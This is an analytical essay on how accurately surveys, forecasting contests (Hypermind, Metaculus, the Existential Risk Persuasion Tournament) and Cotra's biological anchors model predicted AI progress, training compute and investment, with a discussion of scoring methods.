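The choice of question affects the forecast date more than anything that happened in AI between 2016 and 2024. The headline date nearly always comes from the HLMI question. Grace acknowledged this in her announcement of the 2022 results, which Stein-Perlman (2022) shared as *2022 AI expert survey results*, and described leaving out the occupations answers as a bias. The claim that AI researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s is incomplete, because the same survey can also support a date near the end of the century.

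### Quick answers

AI Impacts told respondents to its 2022 questionnaire to expect about 15 minutes of questions and asked for their "current best guesses". In 2023, the typical respondent took about 16 minutes, and 196 people gave lower probabilities for later dates. Those answers were inconsistent, because anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043, and the organisers removed them. Alexander thinks most respondents had never considered the questions in these terms and made up an answer on the spot, which would explain why wording affects the answers so much.

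Grace and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their respondents as experts in AI with no special skill at forecasting, and they count the wording effects as evidence against the accuracy of the results. But they argue that an average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that researchers know the technology better than almost anyone. To address bias in who took part, they paid respondents $50, kept the invitations vague, and compared 369 people who answered with 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely as average to respond, but this and most of the other differences had little connection with the dates people gave for HLMI. In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ*, Grace argues that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

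Those checks make it more likely that the results reflect what AI researchers believe, but they can't show that the beliefs are accurate. Averaging helps when some people guess too early and others too late, but the median forecast in 2022 was too late for every milestone that AI had reached by early 2023, and a larger sample of the same population would have been too late as well. Respondents might have done better with more time and an incentive to be accurate, which is one reason to compare their answers with those of the domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was held the same year and paid its participants.

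## Forecasting contests on Hypermind and Metaculus

A forecasting contest, unlike a survey, pays people according to how accurate their forecasts are. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, whose group had released the MATH benchmark, commissioned one from Hypermind, a website where experienced forecasters compete for prize money. The forecasters had until the end of September to predict the best score any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, with larger payouts for the later dates.

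Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in short videos. The fourth measures robustness against an adversary by having the model classify small pictures from CIFAR-10 that have been slightly altered to fool it.

| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast for June 2022 | Result | Position in the crowd's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
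| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far upper tail |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% | Far upper tail |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast | Towards the upper end |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast | Towards the lower end |

The MATH forecast was almost 38 points too low. The same crowd had expected 52% by June 2025. Minerva, the Google model that set the 2022 record, nearly reached that four-year forecast in the first year.

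Google published Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The best score before that was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When scores jump like this, the result on a single date is a poor test of a forecast. The forecast for 2025 is a better test, and it was also far too low, because the best MATH score had reached 94.8% by January of that year.

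Hypermind's software caused part of the error by capping how wide a forecaster's distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the entrants, thought there was a 40% chance that, without the cap, his range for MMLU would have included the result. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. His *Personal Forecasting Retrospective* puts him 70th out of 146 entrants for 2022, slightly above the median despite his large misses on these two questions.

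Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026. They used software without the cap and gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3%. This makes it hard to blame the miss on the software or on careless entrants.

The forecasters could have allowed for more uncertainty by looking at older benchmarks. For example, scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. One example picked in hindsight proves little, but the history of a few dozen benchmarks would have shown how often scores rise that fast.

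AI researchers might have done even worse. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that he found the 52% forecast for MATH surprisingly high, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But hardly any researchers had written down a forecast, so the comparison rests mostly on his impression of his colleagues.

### Did the forecasters correct?

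In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. He graded them, along with those of Hypermind and Metaculus, in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). By then the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU.

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, slightly below his median, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th, slightly above it. Metaculus forecasters gave similar distributions but predicted slightly more progress, and Steinhardt judged their forecasts a little better than his own.

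This time the MATH result fell inside the Hypermind crowd's range, but the crowd underestimated MMLU again. Its median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, less than five points above the score models had already reached. Steinhardt calculated that combining the methods of two existing models would give 74.2%, and he said publicly that the crowd's forecast looked too low. Hypermind accepted forecasts until 14 August, but the result was still far above the crowd's whole distribution. One entrant suspected that Hypermind's display of the current record had drawn less informed forecasters towards it. He had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months.

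Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had thought he could easily imagine a 14-point gain on MATH from three sources: more training on mathematical text, better prompting of models to reason in steps, and better methods for choosing among many answers to the same problem. He counted the actual gain as 18 points, though the two records are 19.3 points apart. He attributed about 11 points to GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva and 8 to training it on its own correct step-by-step solutions, then subtracted one because it had received less training specific to mathematics. He had foreseen most of these causes, but forgot that new models usually train on more data as well as being larger.

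Steinhardt concluded that AI researchers can forecast well when they write down numbers and have some incentive to be accurate, and that his low opinion of them in 2022 had come from informal conversations. He ranked Hypermind last, behind the specialists and the superforecasters of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. But the ranking depends on two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. GPT-4 set the 2023 record on MMLU, and a version of it with extra mathematical training set the record on MATH, so anyone who foresaw one very strong model would have done well on both.

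Forecasts for later dates are less informative, because a score can't rise above 100%. In August 2023, the median Metaculus forecast for June 2024 was 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU. A perfect score on MATH would have beaten the forecast by only about 11 points, so forecasters could no longer be 38 points too low.

Metaculus also had a longer-range question on MATH, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), which opened in December 2021 and asked for the best score by 2025. The final median of its 76 forecasters was 95%, close to the result of 94.8%, but the question stayed open until the day it resolved, when anyone could look up the leading scores. A fair test would use the forecasts of December 2021, when the best score was about 7%.

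The rules also affected these results. The paper behind the 69.6% score contained another method that added about 10 points, but it didn't count because its training had used data the contest excluded. By August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code had scored 84.3%, and people disagreed about whether that score should count. In early 2022, a clarification on the 2025 question had ruled out calculators, because a short program can solve some competition problems by trying every possible answer.

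### The AI Progress Tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus on a much broader range of subjects than Steinhardt's contest, with deadlines from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the forecasts as they stood when each question closed. The questions fell into four groups: benchmark scores, computing hardware, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

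Prieto found no bias when he pooled all the questions, because the results fell evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts. He got a different result when he divided the questions by subject.

| Subject | Direction of the error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Forecasts too low |
| Computing hardware | Forecasts too high |
| Numbers of papers | Forecasts too high |
| Economic indicators | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

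When forecasters overestimated a result, they usually did so by a wide margin. More results fell below the 10th percentile of a forecast than between the 10th and the 50th, although a well-calibrated crowd would have four times as many in the latter range. Prieto thought that none of the biggest misses came from a paper that happened to appear just before a deadline, as Minerva had in the Hypermind contest.

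The table may mean that AI improved faster than people expected on tests while its effects on the world lagged behind. Prieto raises this possibility but doubts that some of the questions measured AI progress at all. Several were about how many papers on a given subject would appear within about six months, which may depend mostly on when conference deadlines fall.

### Why the hardware questions say little about AI training

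The hardware questions were mainly about the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and about how much computation a graphics chip delivers per dollar. Neither measures how much computation companies use to train their largest models.

Most of the machines in the TOP500 run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest don't contain graphics chips, the type AI developers mainly use. Owners also choose whether to submit their machines, so a company could build an enormous cluster for AI training without affecting the ranking.

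Chip prices are more relevant, but the compute of a training run also depends on spending. It equals the money spent on computing multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. If a forecaster expects chips to deliver twice as many operations per dollar in two years, and they don't improve at all, the forecast is too high by a factor of two. But if companies spend ten times as much on their largest training run over the same period, its compute still rises tenfold.

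The biggest misses on chip prices also had temporary causes. Supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners pushed up the price of graphics chips, so Prieto considered the evidence of bias in this category much weaker. Forecasters expected cheap chips too soon, but that error doesn't show that they overestimated the growth of frontier training.

### How good were the scores?

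The average log score in the tournament was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. If these scores use base-2 logarithms, the tournament forecasts typically gave the true value about 1.6 times the probability density that a uniform distribution would, compared with about 4.5 times for forecasts across the whole site. Prieto concluded that the tournament forecasts had only narrowly beaten chance, despite the prize money.

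A Metaculus staff member objected that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual for the site. Other questions often stay open until the answer is nearly certain, so their forecasts score better at closing time. He suggested using time-averaged scores instead, and Prieto agreed that the difference in timing was an important caveat.

Prieto had also reported that about 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread. The Metaculus employee pointed out that this can be a good result. Someone who knows the exact odds for the total of two dice beats an even spread over the eleven possible totals only two-thirds of the time, because unlikely totals such as 2 and 12 sometimes come up.

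Another reason not to compare the averages is that the log score depends on the range the question's author chose. A forecaster who spreads all the probability evenly over the tenth of the range that contains the answer scores log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If the author had made the range half as wide, the same forecast would have covered a fifth of it and scored 2.3 bits. An average of 2.17 may therefore partly reflect wide ranges on other questions.

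An earlier set of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, had a better average log score of 1.766, but only 11 of its resolved questions were numerical. The participants were leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists. Better forecasters, easier questions or luck could each explain the difference.

In its own review of 152 AI questions, Metaculus responded to a claim that its forecasts on yes-or-no questions were close to chance. That claim relied on a Brier score of 0.237 for a small subset. On all 64 yes-or-no questions, the community forecast scored 0.207, which is what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect to score by always answering 29% or 71%. A second Metaculus forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result away from 50%, scored 0.182. Both scores are clearly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%.

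On numerical questions, the community's continuous ranked probability score was 0.096, better than the 0.172 for an even spread. The adjusted forecast did slightly worse than the community, at 0.103. The community had been overconfident on some of the questions where it scored worst, and the adjustment increased that overconfidence.

Earlier forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions were also less accurate. In one set of figures, the community's Brier score was 0.198 at the end, 0.240 six months earlier and 0.254 a year earlier. The year-ahead score covers only 13 questions, so it is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the crowd knew much that early. Prieto found no such decline on the tournament's numerical questions, where forecasts scored about as well with two years to go as with less than one.

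### The Our World in Data questions

Some Metaculus questions dealt with the largest training runs. In October 2022 the site opened a series on 30 measures tracked by Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics. Three of the measures concern AI or the hardware behind it. People forecast each measure for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. A public tournament covered all 30 questions, and nearly 20 professionals, chosen from the most accurate 2% of Metaculus forecasters, answered 20 of them. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, published in February 2023, presents both sets of forecasts with the professionals' reasoning.

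The professionals expected training compute to double roughly every ten months for at least the next few years. Training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, so doubling at that rate would give about 5 × 10²⁵ by the end of 2025. The reported medians for 2025 are 2.9 × 10²⁵ for the professionals and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for the public tournament. Both medians come second-hand from a scorecard that a language model wrote, but they fit the forecasters' reasoning.

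The largest known training run by the end of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The professionals' forecasts were therefore too low by a factor of about 17, and the public's by about 8. Compute had doubled about every six months instead of every ten months.

The same forecasters overestimated how fast supercomputers would become. One professional took the record of 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and multiplied it by 1.53 each year, the average growth since 2011, to get 3.9 × 10¹⁸ for 2025. The fastest machine on the November 2025 TOP500 list reached 1.8 × 10¹⁸. Supercomputer speed is a misleading stand-in for AI training compute, which the forecasters badly underestimated.

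### Grading the forecasts of AI investment

Metaculus' *What will be total annual investment (in 2021 USD) in AI companies* (2022) covered the third measure. The answer depends heavily on what counts as investment. Our World in Data includes mergers and acquisitions, private investments above $1.5 million, sales of shares to the public, and purchases of minority stakes. This excludes data centres that technology companies build with their own money, which were the largest part of the later spending boom. Good Judgment Open (2023), another forecasting site, ran a parallel question with a starting figure of $176.47 billion for 2021, taken from Stanford University's AI Index.

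The scorecard that gives the compute medians also has medians for investment. The table compares them with the results, all in 2021 dollars.

| Year | Professionals | Public tournament | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $195 billion | $282 billion | $168 billion |
| 2025 | $340 billion | $489 billion | About $490 billion |

The 2023 result is the figure Metaculus displays beside a related question by Aldred and Lifland (2023), *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment in AI*. The AI Index's total for 2025 is reportedly $582 billion, or about $490 billion in 2021 dollars. On these numbers, both groups' forecasts for 2023 were too high. For 2025, the public forecast was almost exactly right, and the professionals' forecast was about 30% too low.

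Using a different series would change the conclusion. Private investment alone was reportedly $345 billion in 2025, or about $290 billion in 2021 dollars. The professionals' forecast looks too high against that figure instead of too low, and the public forecast looks much too high. Both would look too low compared with spending on data centres, but neither group was forecasting that.

### Questions that share a cause

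Counting the questions in a contest exaggerates how much evidence there is, because one event often decides several of them. Suppose a crowd has no bias, so every result has a 50% chance of landing above its median forecast. If 15 questions are independent, 12 or more results will land above the median only 1.8% of the time, and a grader who saw this could reasonably suspect that the forecasts were too low. But suppose the questions form five groups of three, and a different new model decides all three results in each group. Then 12 or more results will land above the median 19% of the time, because this only requires four of the five groups to do so.

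Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective sample size. If *n* questions have an average correlation of *r* between pairs, their average is about as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions. In the example, *r* is 1/7, so 15 questions count as 15 / (1 + 14/7) = 5. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is about three.

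This weakens the evidence for the biases that Prieto found. In his tests, such large differences between benchmarks and each of the other subjects would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but the tests treat the questions as independent. A few language models set many of the benchmark records, and one chip shortage affected many of the hardware prices. Metaculus made the same assumption when it simulated its Brier scores and found that a perfectly calibrated crowd would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Correlation between questions would make the scores vary more, so this record can't rule out a moderate bias.

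Adding forecasters doesn't solve the problem, since they can all be surprised by the same event. They also copy from each other. In the Our World in Data project, the professionals' most common habit was to cite other forecasters' comments and adjust their own numbers, so 20 of them supplied fewer than 20 independent opinions.

Questions from different years are more useful, because they depend on different events. Charles Dillon's *An Examination of Metaculus' Resolved AI Predictions* (2021) covered 64 questions that had resolved before Minerva and ChatGPT appeared. It used forecasts from early in each question's life, to exclude those made when the answer was obvious. Dillon found weak signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The later underestimates of benchmark scores therefore seem to reflect a failure to foresee the language models of 2022 and 2023 more than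 a lasting tendency to be cautious.

Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress up to mid-2023. He didn't assume they would keep underestimating it, because he thought many had already raised their expectations, as he had. In response, Metaculus opened a new question on how much its community would underestimate future benchmark progress.

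## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways of improving forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists answered the same questions about AI under the same rules, so the results help to test whether knowledge of a field or good forecasting habits lead to better predictions. The tournament focused mainly on the chance of human extinction or a lesser catastrophe by 2100, but the organisers also asked about the next few years, partly to see whether people who were accurate in the short run held different views about the long run.

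### How the tournament worked

Philip Tetlock's research team recruited entrants with an advertisement titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which named AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war as the subjects. The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. The experts mostly worked in universities, research laboratories and think tanks. Only some of them specialised in AI, which matters for the questions about training costs.

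*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and resubmitted their forecasts. Forecasting closed after the fourth stage, on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT went online. The tournament had 59 questions, or 172 counting each date in a question separately.

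The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid once the answers were known. Questions about dates as far off as 2100 would resolve too late for this, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This assumes that the best way to guess what careful people will conclude is to look for the right answer yourself, and it fails if everyone shares the same mistake. Participants could also earn rewards for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Each team summarised its arguments in writing, so we can see why many of the forecasts went wrong.

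### Four AI results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) summarises the grading. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions. QuALITY is a multiple-choice test about long passages of text, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is the yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school students.

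| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad forecasts are the easiest to interpret. Participants forecast the year in which an AI would first win gold, and AI systems performed at gold level in July 2025. If we treat this as a yes-or-no question about 2025, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score.

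The other three percentages need more care, because the probability of a test score depends on how finely the grader divides the scale. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the best score will be below 50, a 25% chance that it will be below 60, 50% for below 70, 75% for below 80, and 95% for below 90. The actual score is 85. The forecast is equally good whichever band the grader uses, but the probability it gave the result is 20% for a band from 80 to 90, 25% for 80 to 100, and about 10% for 85 to 90.

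The experts gave 21.4% to the actual MATH result, but some of the remaining 78.6% may have been on higher scores, so the figure alone doesn't show that they expected less progress. A forecaster who spread probability evenly over five bands would have given 20% to whichever one came up. The evidence that the forecasts were too low is the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models did significantly better than participants had expected on all three tests.

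The width of the bands matters much less when we compare the two groups, since both had the same ones. The experts gave the actual results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Better language models led to most of these results, so the four questions aren't independent and we can't multiply the ratios, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Knowledge of the field probably helped the experts, but we can't tell how much from four related questions.

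The tournament's experts had months, colleagues to argue with and prizes for accuracy, but they still expected AI progress to be slower than it was. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in the summer of 2022 made the same mistake after spending about 15 minutes on the survey.

### The cost of training and the price of computation

One question was how much the computation for the most expensive AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. Ajeya Cotra had assumed $1 billion in 2025 for a similar figure in her 2020 model of AI timelines.

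In July 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar (2023) compared these forecasts with newer data in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. They concluded that the superforecasters' figure was already wrong, almost a year and a half before the forecast period ended. They could tell early because the forecast was for the highest spending to date, which can only rise. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI training, estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost about $60 million, so the experts' median could be right only if spending stopped growing for more than a year.

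"Experts" here means all the experts who answered, since too few AI specialists answered to analyse separately. About a third of the experts worked in fields other than AI or general existential risk. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question on costs and efficiency.

The forecasts for later years were even further below the trend. The superforecasters' median forecasts for spending on the largest experiment were $35 million in 2024 and about $300 million in 2050, which imply that spending would double every 8.4 years. Epoch expected it to grow by 34% to 91% a year. Even at 34%, it would go from $35 million to $300 million in just over seven years.

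Participants also forecast the lowest retail price, by the end of 2024, of processor capacity for a billion operations per second. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar converted the superforecasters' median into 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. At that price, repeating GPT-3's training would cost about $450,000. By mid-2023 a dollar already bought more computation than that, and Epoch's estimate of the amount was outside the superforecasters' 90% range. Cotra's forecast was about five times the superforecasters' median and had also proved too low, although part of the difference arose because she allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

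Metaculus forecasters had made the opposite mistake and expected chips to become cheap sooner than they did, so forecasts of chip prices don't show a consistent bias.

### Why the cost forecasts were too low

Some participants started from old price data and, without realising it, predicted that computation would cost more at the end of 2024 than it already did in 2022. They could have corrected this error by looking up the current price, but not by judging trends better.

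Old data also affected the question of how much algorithmic progress would reduce the computation needed to train an image classifier to a standard set in 2012. The reference table's last entry was from May 2019 and showed a 44-fold improvement. Most members of one team extended that trend. Another team noticed that nobody had submitted anything to the leaderboard since and thought people might have lost interest in efficiency, though a lack of submissions is weak evidence of that. The superforecasters' medians implied that the computation needed would halve every 1.6 years. In December 2022, after the tournament had closed, Epoch estimated from past data that it had been halving every nine months.

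The forecasts of training costs had a different problem. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar quote one team whose members disagreed about method. Some applied a modest multiplier to the cost of current projects, while others followed Cotra and expected rapid growth until company budgets stopped it. The team's median was close to the first group's forecasts. Another team thought that costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure" for several years, because PaLM had cost about as much as AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017. Forecasting even a threefold increase in two years may have seemed bold to a team that started from $10 million.

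OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. One team considered this trend and rejected it. If it had held, the largest experiment of 2021 would have cost at least $200 million, but GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. By 2023 or 2024, the largest experiment would have cost $200 billion, more than the entire budgets of the biggest companies. The team was right that costs couldn't rise that fast, but then assumed that they had flattened, when growth could have slowed without stopping. A later analysis with more data found that compute was doubling about every six months, which is still a fourfold increase every year.

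Another argument was that developers were running out of text. Chinchilla had shown that a smaller model trained on more text could do better than a larger one, so one team expected smaller models and less compute in the near term. It thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. But a smaller model does not necessarily take less compute to train. Chinchilla was much smaller than Gopher and still took slightly more.

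Several teams expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to lower the cost of an experiment. That would be true if developers kept training the same models, but they could also spend the savings on more ambitious ones, and competition for customers gave them good reason to. Some participants pointed to that competition. Others thought the money was running out because Meta and Google were cutting costs, and one team considered the possibility that the recent spending was "just researchers showing off".

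Participants thus had access to the arguments for predicting higher spending before forecasting closed. The tournament rewarded people for persuading others towards better forecasts, but on this question the better arguments didn't raise the median forecast enough.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

On two climate questions, the participants overestimated progress. They overestimated how far the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would fall and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air each year. General caution about technology therefore doesn't explain why they underestimated progress in AI.

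| Question for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |
| Most expensive AI experiment | $35 million | $60 million | About $60 million by 2023, before the deadline |

The carbon capture forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60. Both technologies require companies to build and run physical plants, which can take years, whereas a laboratory can set a benchmark record by releasing one model. That may explain part of the difference, but two climate questions are too few to establish it.

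In all three rows, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better results on the AI benchmarks may therefore come partly from a tendency to expect more progress in their own subjects, not only from knowing more about them.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all the graded questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The tournament therefore gives no clear reason to prefer specialists to superforecasters for forecasts of technology in general, though it does give some reason to prefer specialists for forecasts of AI benchmarks.

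### Why simple rules did so well

The graders also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend, and the typical individual did not beat either.

This is less embarrassing than it sounds, because many of the questions were about unlikely events, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, which suited the rules. If someone gives each of 20 such events a 5% chance and none of them happens, the average Brier score is 0.0025, which is very good, but a rule that gives every event no chance scores a perfect zero. That rule would get the worst possible score, 1, on any event that did occur, and a few years without one can't show that 5% was too high.

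Other questions were about quantities that change slowly. For these, the current value is already a good forecast, and adjusting it in response to recent news risks making it worse. Forecasting no change would have failed badly on AI benchmarks, since the record on MATH nearly doubled between mid-2022 and January 2025.

The participants did do much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to about the 3rd percentile. Part of the participants' skill may have been knowing, or looking up, the current state of things and keeping their forecasts fairly close to it. That would explain why they were far more accurate than the public but no more accurate than a rule that does only this.

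Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the field to roughly the 84th percentile. To see why, suppose five people give an event chances of 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 40%, and it doesn't happen. Their average Brier score is 0.034, nearly all of it from the 40% forecast. The median forecast, 3%, scores 0.0009. Most people make a few such mistakes, but on different questions, so the median usually avoids them.

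The median can't correct an error that most of the group shares, such as the one on carbon capture. Overall, the pooled forecasts did slightly better than a forecast of no change, though the evidence for this is weak. There was no sign that they beat trend extrapolation.

### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The organisers had hoped that months of discussion would bring the groups closer to agreement, but in most categories of risk it didn't, as Scott Alexander describes in *The Extinction Tournament*. If the 2025 grading showed that the people who had been most accurate about 2024 mostly held one view of 2100, that would be a reason to take their view more seriously.

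The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about each of the long-run risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

One possible reason is that 38 questions are too few to measure skill well, especially when participants are so similar in accuracy. Random error in the scores shrinks their correlation with anything else. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which would be hard to distinguish from zero with 169 participants.

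The subjects of the questions also matter, because someone who correctly predicts the price of hydrogen hasn't shown much about whether advanced AI would be dangerous. Even the AI questions bear on only part of the disagreement. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for spending and algorithmic progress into Epoch's model of AI timelines and got a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters had said 3.75% when asked directly. The same method gave 65% for the experts, who had said 16%.

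Most of the superforecasters' doubt about transformative AI must therefore have come from something other than their low spending forecasts. They may have rejected the model's other assumptions, or doubted that capable AI would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, as the survey's definition required. Grading a forecast about training costs can't settle either disagreement.

The long-run answers were also inconsistent. The experts gave a 16% chance to transformative AI by 2070, but a 10% chance to growth above 15% in any year up to 2100. The survey defined these as the same event, so the later deadline should have made it more likely. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.75% and 3%. People who give such answers may not have a settled belief that could correlate with their accuracy.

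Most of the questions due in 2030 are still open. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.0001 and the experts' 0.0081, so the question will barely separate the two groups.

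## The biological anchors model of 2020

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices, which the graders compared with the tournament's, come from a model she built to estimate when transformative AI might arrive. Open Philanthropy, where she was a senior researcher, asked her in 2020 for a report on when AI would reach human level, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022).

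Cotra asked the narrower question of when a developer might be able to afford the compute to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies were running. In a 2022 summary of the report, Epoch AI split this into how much compute such a model would take with 2020 algorithms and what year someone could pay for it.

### How much compute it would take

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra estimated how much computation it took to produce such a brain. She used six interpretations of that quantity, which she called biological anchors. Each anchor gives a range of values with a median, and she weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them.

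| Anchor | What it assumes | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A neural network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A neural network with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
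| Long horizon | A neural network with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Her initial estimate for the lifetime anchor was about 10²⁷ FLOP. She thought this was too low, partly because engineers seldom match nature's efficiency. The estimate also implied that a program using as much compute as AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, already had a substantial chance of being transformative.

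The three horizon anchors have 65% of the weight. They multiply the brain's computation per second by the amount of training the network would need, which depends on the effective horizon length, Cotra's term for how long it takes to tell whether a change has made the network better or worse. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a company might wait years. Each step from short to medium to long horizon multiplies the compute by about 300, and Cotra considered the choice of horizon the largest uncertainty in the model.

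### When someone could afford it

The other half of the model consists of three forecasts. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. After that, spending would double every two years until it approached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a limit she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until a dollar bought about a million times as much. Algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

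A training run's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A training budget of $1 billion in 2025 grows to about $5.7 billion in 2030. Under her original inputs, a dollar would then buy roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the run would use about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If better algorithms halve the compute required every 2.5 years, they are 16 times as efficient in 2030 as in 2020, which gives about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute. That is well above the median of the lifetime anchor but far below the median of every other anchor, so the chance of transformative AI by 2030 should be a little over 5%.

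The full model gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late ones, because researchers would have time to find other routes to transformative AI.

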